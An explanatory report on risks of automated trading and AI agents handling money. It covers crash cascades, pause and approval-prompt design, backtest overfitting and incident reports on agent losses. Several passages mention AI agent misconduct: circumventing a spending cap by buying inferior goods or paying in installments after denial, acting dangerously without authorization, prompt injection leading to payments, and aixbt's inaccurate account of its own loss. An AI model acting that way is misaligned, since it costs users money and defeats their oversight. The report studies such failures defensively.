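Hyperliquid's ratio appears to have been far lower. Forced sales on its order book came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million in total, 1.14 times as much, which implies a ratio of about 0.12. This estimate may be too low, because it counts all sales in the first half hour as part of the initial shock, even any that were triggered by earlier ones. Garcia Seuma also estimated the ratio from how far forced sales moved the price and how many positions were close to liquidation, and that estimate never exceeded 0.2.

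Hyperliquid's backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book, absorbed 63% of the forced selling, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Exchanges without a backstop may have had a higher ratio. The measurement also leaves out sales on one exchange that lowered prices on another, so the chain reaction across the whole market could have been stronger.

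If the low ratio is right, there was less of a chain reaction for a pause to interrupt than on GDAX. A pause might still have helped by giving buyers time to return.

Binance had something like an unintended partial pause between 21:18 and 21:51 UTC, when transfers between customers' accounts on the exchange slowed down but forced liquidations continued. Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) reproduces Binance's admission that the delays affected customers' ability to add collateral in time. A customer could therefore have lost a position despite having enough money at Binance to save it, because the money was in the wrong account.

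Payment Expert reports the BIS's finding that an outage restricted customers from closing positions, but Binance maintains that its core trading systems worked normally. Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025) reports that USDe, a coin used as collateral and designed to stay near one dollar, fell to 65 cents on Binance itself. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that Binance paid affected customers about $283 million, then announced another $300 million for people who had suffered forced liquidations.

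Binance had an earlier outage on May 19, 2021, when bitcoin fell 30%. *Bitcoin Flash Crash on May 19, 2021* (Baumgartner, Guettler and Kim, 2022) found that Binance had stopped trading for retail clients during the crash. The gap between its bitcoin futures price and other exchanges' prices grew to seven times its usual size. The paper also found statistical irregularities in the trading data that Binance later filled in. Manipulation is a plausible explanation, according to the paper, but the evidence is indirect. Even without manipulation, a halt that applies only to small customers leaves them holding positions while everyone else can still trade.

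When an exchange can't sell a customer's failing position for enough to cover the loan, it may close other customers' profitable positions on the other side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on one day in October 2025, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Suppose a bot holds $10,000 of a coin and has an equal bet that the coin will fall, so the two cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, the bot is left with $10,000 of a crashing coin and an incorrect record of its own position.

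### Many programs acting alike

A stop-loss order that is sensible for one person becomes dangerous when thousands of people set theirs at similar prices. The same is true of automatic stops in trading systems. In 2010, many trading firms' systems paused because prices were moving too fast. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. The market makers' risk controls had the same effect in October 2025.

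Retail bots can trade alike because their users copy a popular strategy or keep a vendor's default settings. AI agents could do the same because many run on the same few models, which lawmakers have started to worry about. If 10,000 people each give an agent $5,000 and tell it to sell when the news looks bad, one headline could produce $50 million of sales within a minute. Sales of that size would hardly affect the S&P 500, but an order for several million dollars was enough to start a crash on GDAX.

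Limits on each account don't prevent a crash caused by many agents trading at once, since every agent could be within its own limit. Only the exchange, or perhaps a broker with many of these customers, sees the orders together. A broker could spread them over several minutes, but customers whose trades went last might get worse prices, so it would need a fair way to decide who goes first.

### Pausing an AI agent halfway through a task

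A pause helps only if something measurable triggers it, the paused state is safe, and someone acts during it. CME's stop logic met all three conditions in 2010. It compared the next prices with a set range and stopped the whole E-mini market, and professional traders placed new orders within five seconds.

The trigger should probably be something that has already happened. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier study by Garcia Seuma, looked for warning signs before seven large crypto crashes and found none that worked in all of them. An exchange can still measure how far a price has moved, and a user's software can do something similar for an agent:

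- For a trade, it can compare the order's price with a second source, or count the agent's orders in the past hour.
- For a purchase, it can check whether the total at checkout is higher than the amount the user approved.
- For a transfer, it can check whether the recipient is on the user's list.

"Pause if the agent does something strange" isn't a usable trigger, because another model would have to judge what is strange.

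The magnet effect might also occur with AI agents. An agent that has spent $450 and knows it will be paused at $500 might buy an inferior product for $50 to finish the task. The agent doesn't need to know the exact threshold if the software enforces it.

An agent is harder to pause safely than a market because everything else keeps changing while the agent is paused. When an exchange halts a stock, nobody can trade it there, so the price doesn't change.

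Pausing a purchase before payment is usually safe, since the worst outcome is a missed offer. Pausing just after payment is much less safe, because an agent that hasn't recorded the confirmation may pay again when it restarts. The payment company can prevent this by giving each purchase a unique number and refusing a second payment with the same number. When a purchase has several parts, a pause can also leave the user with only some of them, such as a nonrefundable flight but no hotel. The agent should therefore confirm that both are available and book the refundable part first.

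The danger of delaying a transfer depends on its purpose. Delaying $2,000 to an unknown recipient does little harm and may stop a theft. But if the money is going to a broker that is about to sell the user's holdings, a delay can cause the loss that the transfer was meant to prevent, as Binance's customers discovered. Any pause on a crypto transfer must come before the agent sends it, because nobody can recall it afterward.

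A trade made with the user's own cash is fairly safe to pause, provided the software also cancels any open orders. Pausing a two-part trade midway is not safe, because if an agent buys $10,000 of a coin and is paused before it places the offsetting bet, the user carries the full risk until the pause ends. The software should pause such a trade before the first order or after the second. If the trade uses borrowed money, the lender can still sell the user's holdings while the agent is paused.

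A five-second pause gave trading firms' software enough time to respond in 2010, but a person can't respond that quickly and may be asleep. Another program can use a short pause to get the actual balance and open orders from the broker and compare them with the agent's record. That check would find a duplicate payment or a position closed by auto-deleveraging.

For everything else, the user has to choose in advance what happens if nobody answers. Cancelling is a reasonable default for a purchase or a transfer to someone new. It may be better to let a collateral top-up go through, up to a fixed amount and only to the user's own account at the lender. Neither waiting nor selling is safe in a crash if the position was bought with borrowed money.

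## Performance data on people who use automated strategies

A bot can lose money without malfunctioning. For example, a bot that buys $100 of a coin every time the price falls 2% can place every order correctly and still lose money if the coin loses 80% of its value over a year. Brokerage records include losses like these as well as other customers' gains.

### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

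People usually judge a strategy by a backtest, which applies its rules to past prices and adds up the profit it would have made. A backtest is good for catching programming mistakes but much worse for predicting whether the strategy will make money, because people tend to test many versions and keep the best one.

Suppose a strategy involves no skill and has a 50% chance of beating the market in any month. The chance that it does so in at least ten months out of 12 is 79/4,096, or about 2%. Someone who tries 100 unrelated strategies like this has an 86% chance of finding at least one with such a record, and someone who tries 1,000 can expect to find about 19. The next year, these winners will beat the market in about six months out of 12, like the rest. Choosing a strategy because it happens to fit past data is an example of overfitting.

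Professionals often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of its returns. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the annual ratio measured over *y* years will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. If 100 independent strategies all have true ratios of zero, the best measured ratio among them will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or roughly 2.5/√*y*, which is 2.5 with one year of data and 1.1 with five.

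*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that testing a fairly small number of versions of a strategy is enough to produce an impressive backtest. It also points out that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot tell how overfitted the result is. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) note in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can easily run through millions of variations.

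*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies with their results on at least six months of later prices. The strategies were written on Quantopian, a website where the public could build and test trading programs. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

Some of that is noise. By the formula above, a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even an excellent backtest would have predicted such short records poorly. But the study found that the more times someone had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short, which is what overfitting would produce. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more useful predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A backtest may therefore give a user some idea of how much a strategy's value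 will swing, even if it is little help in predicting profit.

Strategies developed by professionals also perform worse in live use than in backtests. Alpha Architect (2018) summarizes a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted, in which the median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use.

Automated strategies can still work. Guecioueur (2023) found that investors who used machine learning on a trading platform could benefit substantially, but their results on new data varied widely, even among strategies that used exactly the same information. A customer therefore learns very little about how a bot will perform from hearing that it "uses machine learning."

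A strategy can also stop working because other people start using it. Goyder (2025), in *At 10 AM, Stock Options Soar as Retail Traders Unleash New Bots*, reports that US retail trading clusters at 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., which may let better-equipped traders exploit it. Suppose an option usually costs $2.00, but sellers have learned to ask $2.05 just before 10 a.m. A bot that buys at 10 overpays by 2.5% each time. A backtest on prices from before the bots became popular would miss this cost.

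### Copying the trader at the top of the list

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, a user picks another trader and the platform repeats that trader's orders in the user's account. The user doesn't run any backtests, but a ranking of past returns creates much the same problem. In 2018, eToro ranked 193,701 users. If all of them had traded at random, with a 50% chance of beating the market each month, about 47 would have beaten it 12 months in a row.

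*Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested how such rankings affect risk-taking in an experiment with 176 students at Heidelberg University. Each student chose one of four assets and decided how long to hold it, up to 40 periods. The safest asset never changed in price. In each period, the riskiest had a 4% chance of crashing to half its starting price and staying there. If it didn't crash, it was equally likely to rise 10% or fall 3%. Over all 40 periods, its chance of crashing was about 80%.

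The students then made the same kind of choice again. A baseline group of 80 repeated the task. A second group of 48 first saw a list of the baseline group's earlier choices and profits, with the highest earners at the top. The remaining 48 saw the same list and could also click to copy someone on it, which meant receiving whatever that person had earned in the second round.

In the second round, 32.5% of the baseline group chose the riskiest asset, compared with 48% of those who saw the list. Among those who could also copy, 65% either chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had chosen it in the first round. Seventeen students copied, and 12 of them picked the top earner. Students who had been more cautious in an earlier choice between lotteries were more likely to copy, so the feature attracted the people least suited to the risk.

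The students who could copy also earned the most on average, but this was mostly luck. Most copiers had followed the top earner, who unexpectedly switched to a safer asset in the second round and did well with it.

The groups were small and average earnings were only €11.66, so the exact percentages may not apply to people investing their savings. Apesteguia and colleagues cite a 2014 study of eToro data, which found that copied trades were more likely than ordinary ones to make a profit, but that the profits were smaller and the losses typically larger. A high win rate can therefore be misleading. A trader who makes $1 on each of 90 trades and loses $12 on each of ten others wins 90% of the time but ends up $30 behind.

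The way platforms pay the traders being copied may not help either. ZuluTrade paid them based on their copiers' trading volume, which rewards frequent trading whether or not the copiers profit.

### What the Indian data can separate

India has unusually good records because its exchanges tag orders that come from algorithms. In August 2026, the country's securities regulator, SEBI, published a study of people who trade futures and options on shares and share indexes. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) found that 87.7% of individuals lost money in the year to March 2026, and that the average result was a loss of ₹117,000. For comparison, about three-quarters of the traders whose income was on record had declared less than ₹500,000 a year.

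The study also divides individual traders into those who placed at least one algorithmic order during the year and those who placed none. The algorithmic group made up 15% of individual traders in the latest year and accounted for 30% of individuals' losses over two years, before costs. Taken at face value, these figures imply that its members lost about two and a half times as much per person as other individual traders.

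The difference doesn't show that bots caused larger losses. A single order tagged as algorithmic puts someone in the group, and all of that person's losses then count, including those on trades made by hand. The tag can also appear when a broker's software automatically closes a customer's position near the end of the day, so someone who has never used a bot can count as an algorithmic trader. People who leave such positions open are probably active short-term traders who would have larger losses anyway.

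Among professionals, by contrast, firms that used algorithms made 99% of the profits earned by foreign investors and by firms trading their own money. Since one trader's gain in these markets is roughly another's loss before costs, a retail bot may well be losing money to a better program.

Leverage and frequent trading also make these results harder to interpret. Options accounted for 92% of individuals' losses, and an option can lose its entire value after a small move in the share price. Costs raised the share of individuals who lost money from 82.1% to 87.7%. Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that another SEBI study, on trading behavior, found higher rates of loss among people who traded more heavily relative to their capital. About 90% of those who lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost again the next year.

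High loss rates are common in leveraged trading elsewhere, with or without bots. Patankar and Rath cite a European review in which 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price moves. A bot user in such a market would probably have lost money trading by hand too.

Comparing the same person's automated and manual trades helps isolate the effect of automation. *When Human Meet Algorithm* (Ghosh, Li and Zhang, 2025) makes this comparison for ordinary shares on India's National Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Over the ten trading days after each trade, the shares people traded by hand did 0.26% worse than the market, and those they traded by algorithm did 0.15% worse. The algorithmic trades were also less volatile.

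Automation therefore seems to have helped these investors, though not enough to keep up with the market. It probably helped partly by reducing the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The benefit was larger for people who were less wealthy or less diversified.

The comparison is imperfect because investors chose which trades to automate and may have kept the harder decisions for themselves. The returns also exclude fees, which add up for frequent traders. The median algorithm user made 75 trades a year, compared with seven for the median investor. Algorithm users were also younger and more often male, so comparing their overall results with everyone else's would mix the effect of the software with the habits of the people who choose it.

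### Robo-advisers

Automation has a better record when the task is easier. A robo-adviser uses software to recommend or manage a portfolio, usually a diversified one. Ghosh and colleagues review several studies of robo-advisers. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found that customers of an Indian broker diversified better, showed less bias and got better results after they began using its portfolio tool. Bianchi and Brière (2021) and Rossi and Utkus (2024) also found that investors did better after following a robo-adviser's advice or letting it manage their money.

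These studies mostly compare people before and after they sign up, and people who sign up may also have started taking more care with their money. But there is good reason to expect a real benefit, because diversification doesn't depend on predicting prices. Suppose a share's annual return has a standard deviation of 30%. Spreading the same money equally over 20 such shares, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, lowers the standard deviation to about 17% without changing the expected return.

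A trading bot usually has to predict something that other traders have missed, while a robo-adviser can help by doing what textbooks recommend and many people never get around to. For the same reason, an AI agent that moves a fixed sum into a diversified fund each month is a safer choice than one that tries to pick stocks that will rise.

### Fraud sold as a trading bot

Some customers lose money because no real strategy exists. The CFTC's *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines* describes Mirror Trading International, whose founder, Cornelius Steynberg, stole more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people over about three years. Customers could join with as little as $100 in bitcoin, with "no trading experience required." Losses like these don't belong in statistics on how bots perform, because they result from theft rather than trading.

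The CFTC says scammers claim returns of tens of thousands of percent and "win" rates of 100%. A real bot can have a 100% win rate if it sells only at a profit, because the coins that have fallen stay in the account and don't count as completed trades. Customers should therefore ask for the value of the whole account, including unsold coins.

An honest vendor can also have a misleading record. A company that tests 1,000 strategies and sells the best one may believe in it, and every figure in its advertisement may be accurate. The practical difference between an honest vendor and a fraudulent one is who holds the money. A customer who gives an honest vendor a trade-only key can check the results at the exchange and delete the key, but someone who sends coins to a vendor has to trust whatever balance the vendor displays. The CFTC (2025) has since warned that criminals are using generative AI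 to make convincing imitations of trading platforms, so a professional-looking website is no reassurance.

### Judging an agent before trusting it with more

A spending limit protects a user from the worst result of a bad strategy but doesn't improve the strategy. If a bot loses 1% of its balance every week, it will lose about 41% in a year, which is about $2,030 from a $5,000 account or $203 from a $500 account. If the user refills the account whenever it runs low, the limit no longer protects them.

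Starting with a small amount and adding more after good results is a weak safeguard, because it takes years to distinguish skill from luck. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which would be respectable, needs about 16 years before its expected cumulative return is two standard deviations above zero. A profitable first month is therefore almost no evidence of skill. Backtests of an AI agent can also mislead because the language model may have learned during training what happened in the test period.

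A user can find out whether an agent follows instructions much sooner than whether it trades well. A few weeks of small orders may reveal that it buys twice or picks the wrong stock, and the user can spot those mistakes without knowing whether the trades were wise.

Even then, a clean record may not show that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets one purchase in seven wrong has almost a 5% chance of making 20 test purchases without an error. The calculation also assumes that later purchases resemble the test. If all 20 were from familiar shops, the user has learned little about how the agent will handle an unfamiliar one, so there is a good case for keeping a lower purchase limit for new sellers.

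## Records of ignored warnings and routine approvals

A user could also have the agent ask before it pays an unfamiliar seller, but an approval prompt prevents a loss only if the user notices that something is wrong. Knight's staff could ignore the 97 e-mails because nothing required them to reply. Almost ten years later, two warnings did require a response from a Citigroup trader, who clicked through both and sent a mistaken order.

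### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm £27.8 million, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives these figures for the order:

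| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked before trading | $255 billion |
| Passed to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The trader checked the order's size before sending it. The field they looked at multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down that morning and the system used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

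A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. It had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all," and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list. The most useful warning would have been the one about the order's total value, but it was at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the firm. The warning gave no figure, because the system couldn't calculate one without the price feed.

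A second pop-up did show a total, about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked OK, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader may have treated this pop-up as a formality because they had just seen the number they expected.

### Hard blocks and dismissible warnings

Citigroup's system had hard blocks, which are pre-trade limits that the trader can't override, and soft blocks, which only produce warnings that the trader can dismiss. Of the 711 alerts, 646 came from soft blocks and didn't stop any orders. The other 65 came from hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of orders even though the trader hadn't read the list of alerts.

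The hard blocks let the rest through because they applied to each company's shares separately, with a limit of $2 billion per company. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The London desk had only a warning, at $100 million. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total would have cancelled the entire order.

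New York's limit was almost 70 times the size of the sale the London trader intended, so it would not have interfered with normal work. But a limit that loose lets smaller mistakes through. If the trader had typed an extra zero and entered $580 million, only a warning could have caught it. If people read them, warnings are still useful for orders that are unusual but sometimes correct.

### A $50 million swap confirmed on a phone

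On March 12, 2026, someone used the public interface of Aave, a crypto lending service, to exchange $50.4 million of a dollar-linked coin for Aave's own coin and received about $36,000 worth. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) reports that the interface had displayed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)," meaning the order was far too large for the market and would get a terrible price. The user also had to tick a box accepting that they might lose everything, which Aave's records show they did on a phone.

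The warning was accurate. In *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, yyctrader reports that the quoted price was already 99.9% below market value before the user confirmed. CoW Swap, the service that arranged the trade, admitted that an outdated setting had rejected better quotes. Even those quotes would have lost about 90% of the money, so the user's best protection was to cancel. The order had a minimum price, but the software had taken it from the bad quote.

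The user's reasons are unknown because they had not contacted either company by March 15. Like other reports of losses, the case can't show how often the warning works.

Aave has since started blocking swaps with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the protection off in the settings. Changing a setting is harder to do by reflex than ticking a box on the swap screen, but the protection won't help a user who turns it off for one trade and forgets to turn it back on.

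### What a 97% approval rate means

AI coding agents provide much more data on how people respond to prompts, because they may ask permission dozens of times a day to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

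Such a high rate could mean that almost all the requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and a user approves 98% of the harmless ones. Their overall approval rate is about 97% if they reject every harmful request and about 98% if they approve every one. Harmful requests are too rare for anyone to tell from the overall rate whether the user is catching them.

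Most requests are probably harmless. When Anthropic ran an automated check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the check blocked only 0.4% of them. OpenAI has a separate AI agent review some of its coding agent's requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them. Fatigue can't explain those approvals because the reviewers are automated, but they may be too lenient. Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had tried something dangerous without its user's authorization.

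People also seem to stop paying attention to approval requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but 3% of individual requests. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants a different design. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Growing trust could explain this rise, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

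*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. (Some reports involved both problems.)

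### Experiments with harmful requests

Planting harmful requests is a more direct way to test whether people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

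Anthropic was promoting the automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest. The exact percentages may not apply to people protecting their own money, although Citigroup's trader clicked OK despite having plenty to lose.

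In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action allowed 94% of the required ones and 40% of the extra ones, so they weren't approving everything blindly. About a third of them let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Some may have wanted the pass, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake.

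Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable, because anyone who chose "never" was not asked, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers later. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

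Better information in the prompt seems to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send report.csv. The request looks fine unless the user knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

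With an ordinary approval prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests. When they also saw the original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When the prompt used the same facts to state what the action would do, they approved 24%. The drop from 32.5% to 24% could be due to chance. The volunteers also took longer, a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Half of all the requests were harmful, which probably kept people alert, so the study can't show how well such prompts work for someone who sees one harmful request in several hundred.

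### Two hundred small purchases and one large one

The strongest argument for approval prompts is that only the user knows for certain what they meant. Prompts make most sense for actions that are rare, large and hard to undo. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents at the time usually completed a whole task and left the user to inspect the result. Checking at the end is reasonable for a draft document but too late for a payment the user can't get back.

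Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases of $5 each, 1% of them mistaken, and then tries to pay $5,000 to the wrong seller. The mistaken purchases cost the user $10 in total, while approving all 200 at 16 seconds each would take about 53 minutes. If detection rates match those in Anthropic's experiment, the user has a 17% chance of catching the $5,000 error when it is the first request they see, and a 5% chance after 50 prompts.

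| Rule | Prompts | Expected loss on the large payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask about every payment | 201 | $4,750 |
| Ask only above $100 | 1 | $4,150 |
| Refuse anything above $1,000 | 0 | $0 |

Asking less often saves almost an hour and improves the user's chances a little, but the hard limit protects the user far more. Many people would check a $5,000 request more carefully than the testers checked a computer command. Even if users caught 80% of such errors, the expected loss would be $1,000 per error. However, a user who really wants to spend $5,000 must first raise the limit or make the payment personally.

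The two thresholds work well together. The agent can pay up to $100 on its own, must ask before paying between $100 and $1,000, and can't pay more. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order of checks, in which software blocks prohibited actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. A refundable $300 hotel booking might therefore need less scrutiny than a $150 crypto transfer.

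A rough calculation can help set the lower threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *c* the chance that the user catches the error, and *L* the amount they couldn't recover. Asking prevents an expected loss of *p* × *c* × *L*, which should exceed the value of the user's time. At $20 an hour, 16 seconds is worth about 9 cents. If *p* is 1% and *c* is 17%, asking is worthwhile when *L* is above about $53. If *c* drops to 5%, the threshold rises to about $180. The calculation ignores how each prompt reduces the user's attention to later ones, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher.

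Both thresholds should also apply to running totals. Otherwise, an agent that can pay $99 without asking could pay the same seller 50 times and spend $4,950. This could happen even without a thief. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request, so an agent that can't make one large payment might try to pay in installments.

### Wording, delays and a second channel

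A prompt for the $5,000 payment could say that the money will go to a seller the user has never paid before and that the user may not be able to get it back. The amount and recipient should come from the payment company's records, not from the agent. The approval should cover only that payment, so the agent can't change the recipient afterward. Figures alone aren't always enough, as with the $196 billion total at Citigroup. Adding that the order was thousands of times larger than the desk's usual orders, if that was true, might have helped.

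A delay gives someone time to correct a hasty approval. Citigroup's algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, and other controls suspended many of the orders. When the trader cancelled about 14 minutes later, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. Citigroup told Quartz the incident was an individual error "identified and corrected within minutes." The trader found the error in a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares when they had expected the opposite. The teams responsible for monitoring the orders had not alerted the trader.

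A user can get a similar second look by having the bank or broker send large requests to their phone and wait before carrying them out. The phone should show the amount and recipient again, since a bare request to confirm would make it easy to approve by reflex again. A separate device also helps if the agent controls the user's browser, where it might be able to click the approval button itself.

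Another person can provide the second look instead. After an earlier trading error in 2018, Citigroup told the PRA that it was stopping traders from sending market orders without a senior desk head's approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who built a prototype that sent an agent's sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review. The engineer dropped it when Anthropic's automated check became available, but still personally reviews work that affects other teams. Neither example shows how many losses the extra review prevented, and a second reviewer who receives 200 requests a day may also start approving them out of habit.

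## Incident reports on AI agents that lost money

A review before payment might have prevented several of the best-known losses by AI agents, because the agents could send money without approval. Most of these cases involve cryptocurrency, so anyone can check the blockchain, a public ledger, to see how many coins left a wallet, when they left and which address received them. The ledger doesn't record why the agent sent them, so we mostly depend on what the agent's owner, the company behind it or the agent itself said afterward.

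Losses with different causes call for different safeguards. An agent can make a mistake on its own (agent error). Someone can write text that leads the agent to pay them (hostile input, which includes prompt injection). A thief can use a stolen password or key to give orders directly (stolen access). Bad design, such as a wallet with no limit on payments, can make any of these losses larger.

### Two explanations for aixbt's loss

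aixbt is a crypto trading account on X whose developers present it as an AI agent. In March 2025, it lost about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $100,000. The account posted that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon," and many people concluded that a stranger had talked an AI into handing over its money.

Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes rxbt, an X user affiliated with the project, who denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. According to rxbt, a hacker got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payments.

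aixbt's own posts are poor evidence about the cause. It also gave the total loss as 30 ether, which was wrong. After rxbt's explanation appeared, it stopped talking about bait and told people to expect better security once its servers had moved. A language model can write a plausible explanation of an event without having any record of what happened.

The maintainers' version is more specific, and in it they admit a failure in their own security. But they had a reason to prefer it, since customers may forgive a stolen login more easily than an agent that any stranger can trick. A company's account of a breach can also be wrong, as when 3Commas denied a leak that it later confirmed. Stolen access still seems the more likely cause.

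### How Lobstar Wilde gave away 52 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 and gave it an X account and a crypto wallet holding $50,000. According to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), Pash also told it to "make no mistakes." Within three days of going live, the agent had sent a stranger about 52 million tokens of a coin named after it.

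Strangers, not Pash, had created the coin, and they gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and a fee on every trade. The agent soon began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

Pash's blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, explains what went wrong. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run their own AI agents. On February 22, the agent stopped working because it had produced a tool name longer than its model provider's 200-character limit. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every later request until Pash started a new conversation.

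Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file, but the crash didn't trigger that step. In the new conversation, the agent got its personality and list of tools from files and read old transcripts to find out what it had been doing. It rediscovered its habit of giving to beggars but not that it already held 52 million tokens.

Someone then asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency), supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its own coin and checked its balance only afterward. It assumed all 52 million tokens in its balance came from that purchase and sent them all.

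Pash first suspected prompt injection but ruled it out. In this account, the agent read its balance correctly but was wrong about where the tokens had come from, which doesn't fit the speculation that it had misplaced a decimal point. The beggar's story may well have been a lie, but the agent was willing to give money to beggars anyway, so the loss is best described as agent error.

The lost memory may not be the whole explanation. Pash writes that the agent's only record of the 52 million tokens was in the conversation that crashed, but also that the agent read transcripts of its old conversations afterward. If those transcripts included an earlier balance check, the agent overlooked it. This is hard to settle because only Pash has described the agent's logs in any detail.

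News reports and databases have simplified the cause. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, attributes the loss to a misunderstood request, and Finder similarly describes an agent misreading a plain-language instruction. By Pash's account, the agent understood the request. A model that was better at understanding requests could therefore make the same mistake.

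### What the tokens were worth

Reports agree fairly well on the number of tokens but not on their value:

| Source of the figure | Value |
|---|---:|
| Pash | about $450,000 |
| OECD's entry | $441,000 |
| The agent itself | about $250,000 |
| Recipient's reported sale | about $40,000 |

The OECD's figure implies a price of about 0.85 cents per token. At that price, $300 would have bought around 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 1,500 times the intended number.

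Multiplying the 52 million tokens by the latest price overstates what they could have sold for, because a sale that large pushes the price down. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold them all for around $40,000, about 9% of their $441,000 paper value. Publicity then raised the price, and the same tokens were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper.

$40,000 is probably the closest estimate of what Pash could have raised by selling the tokens that day, though a slower sale might have brought in more. The tokens had cost the wallet about $300, because nearly all of them were a gift.

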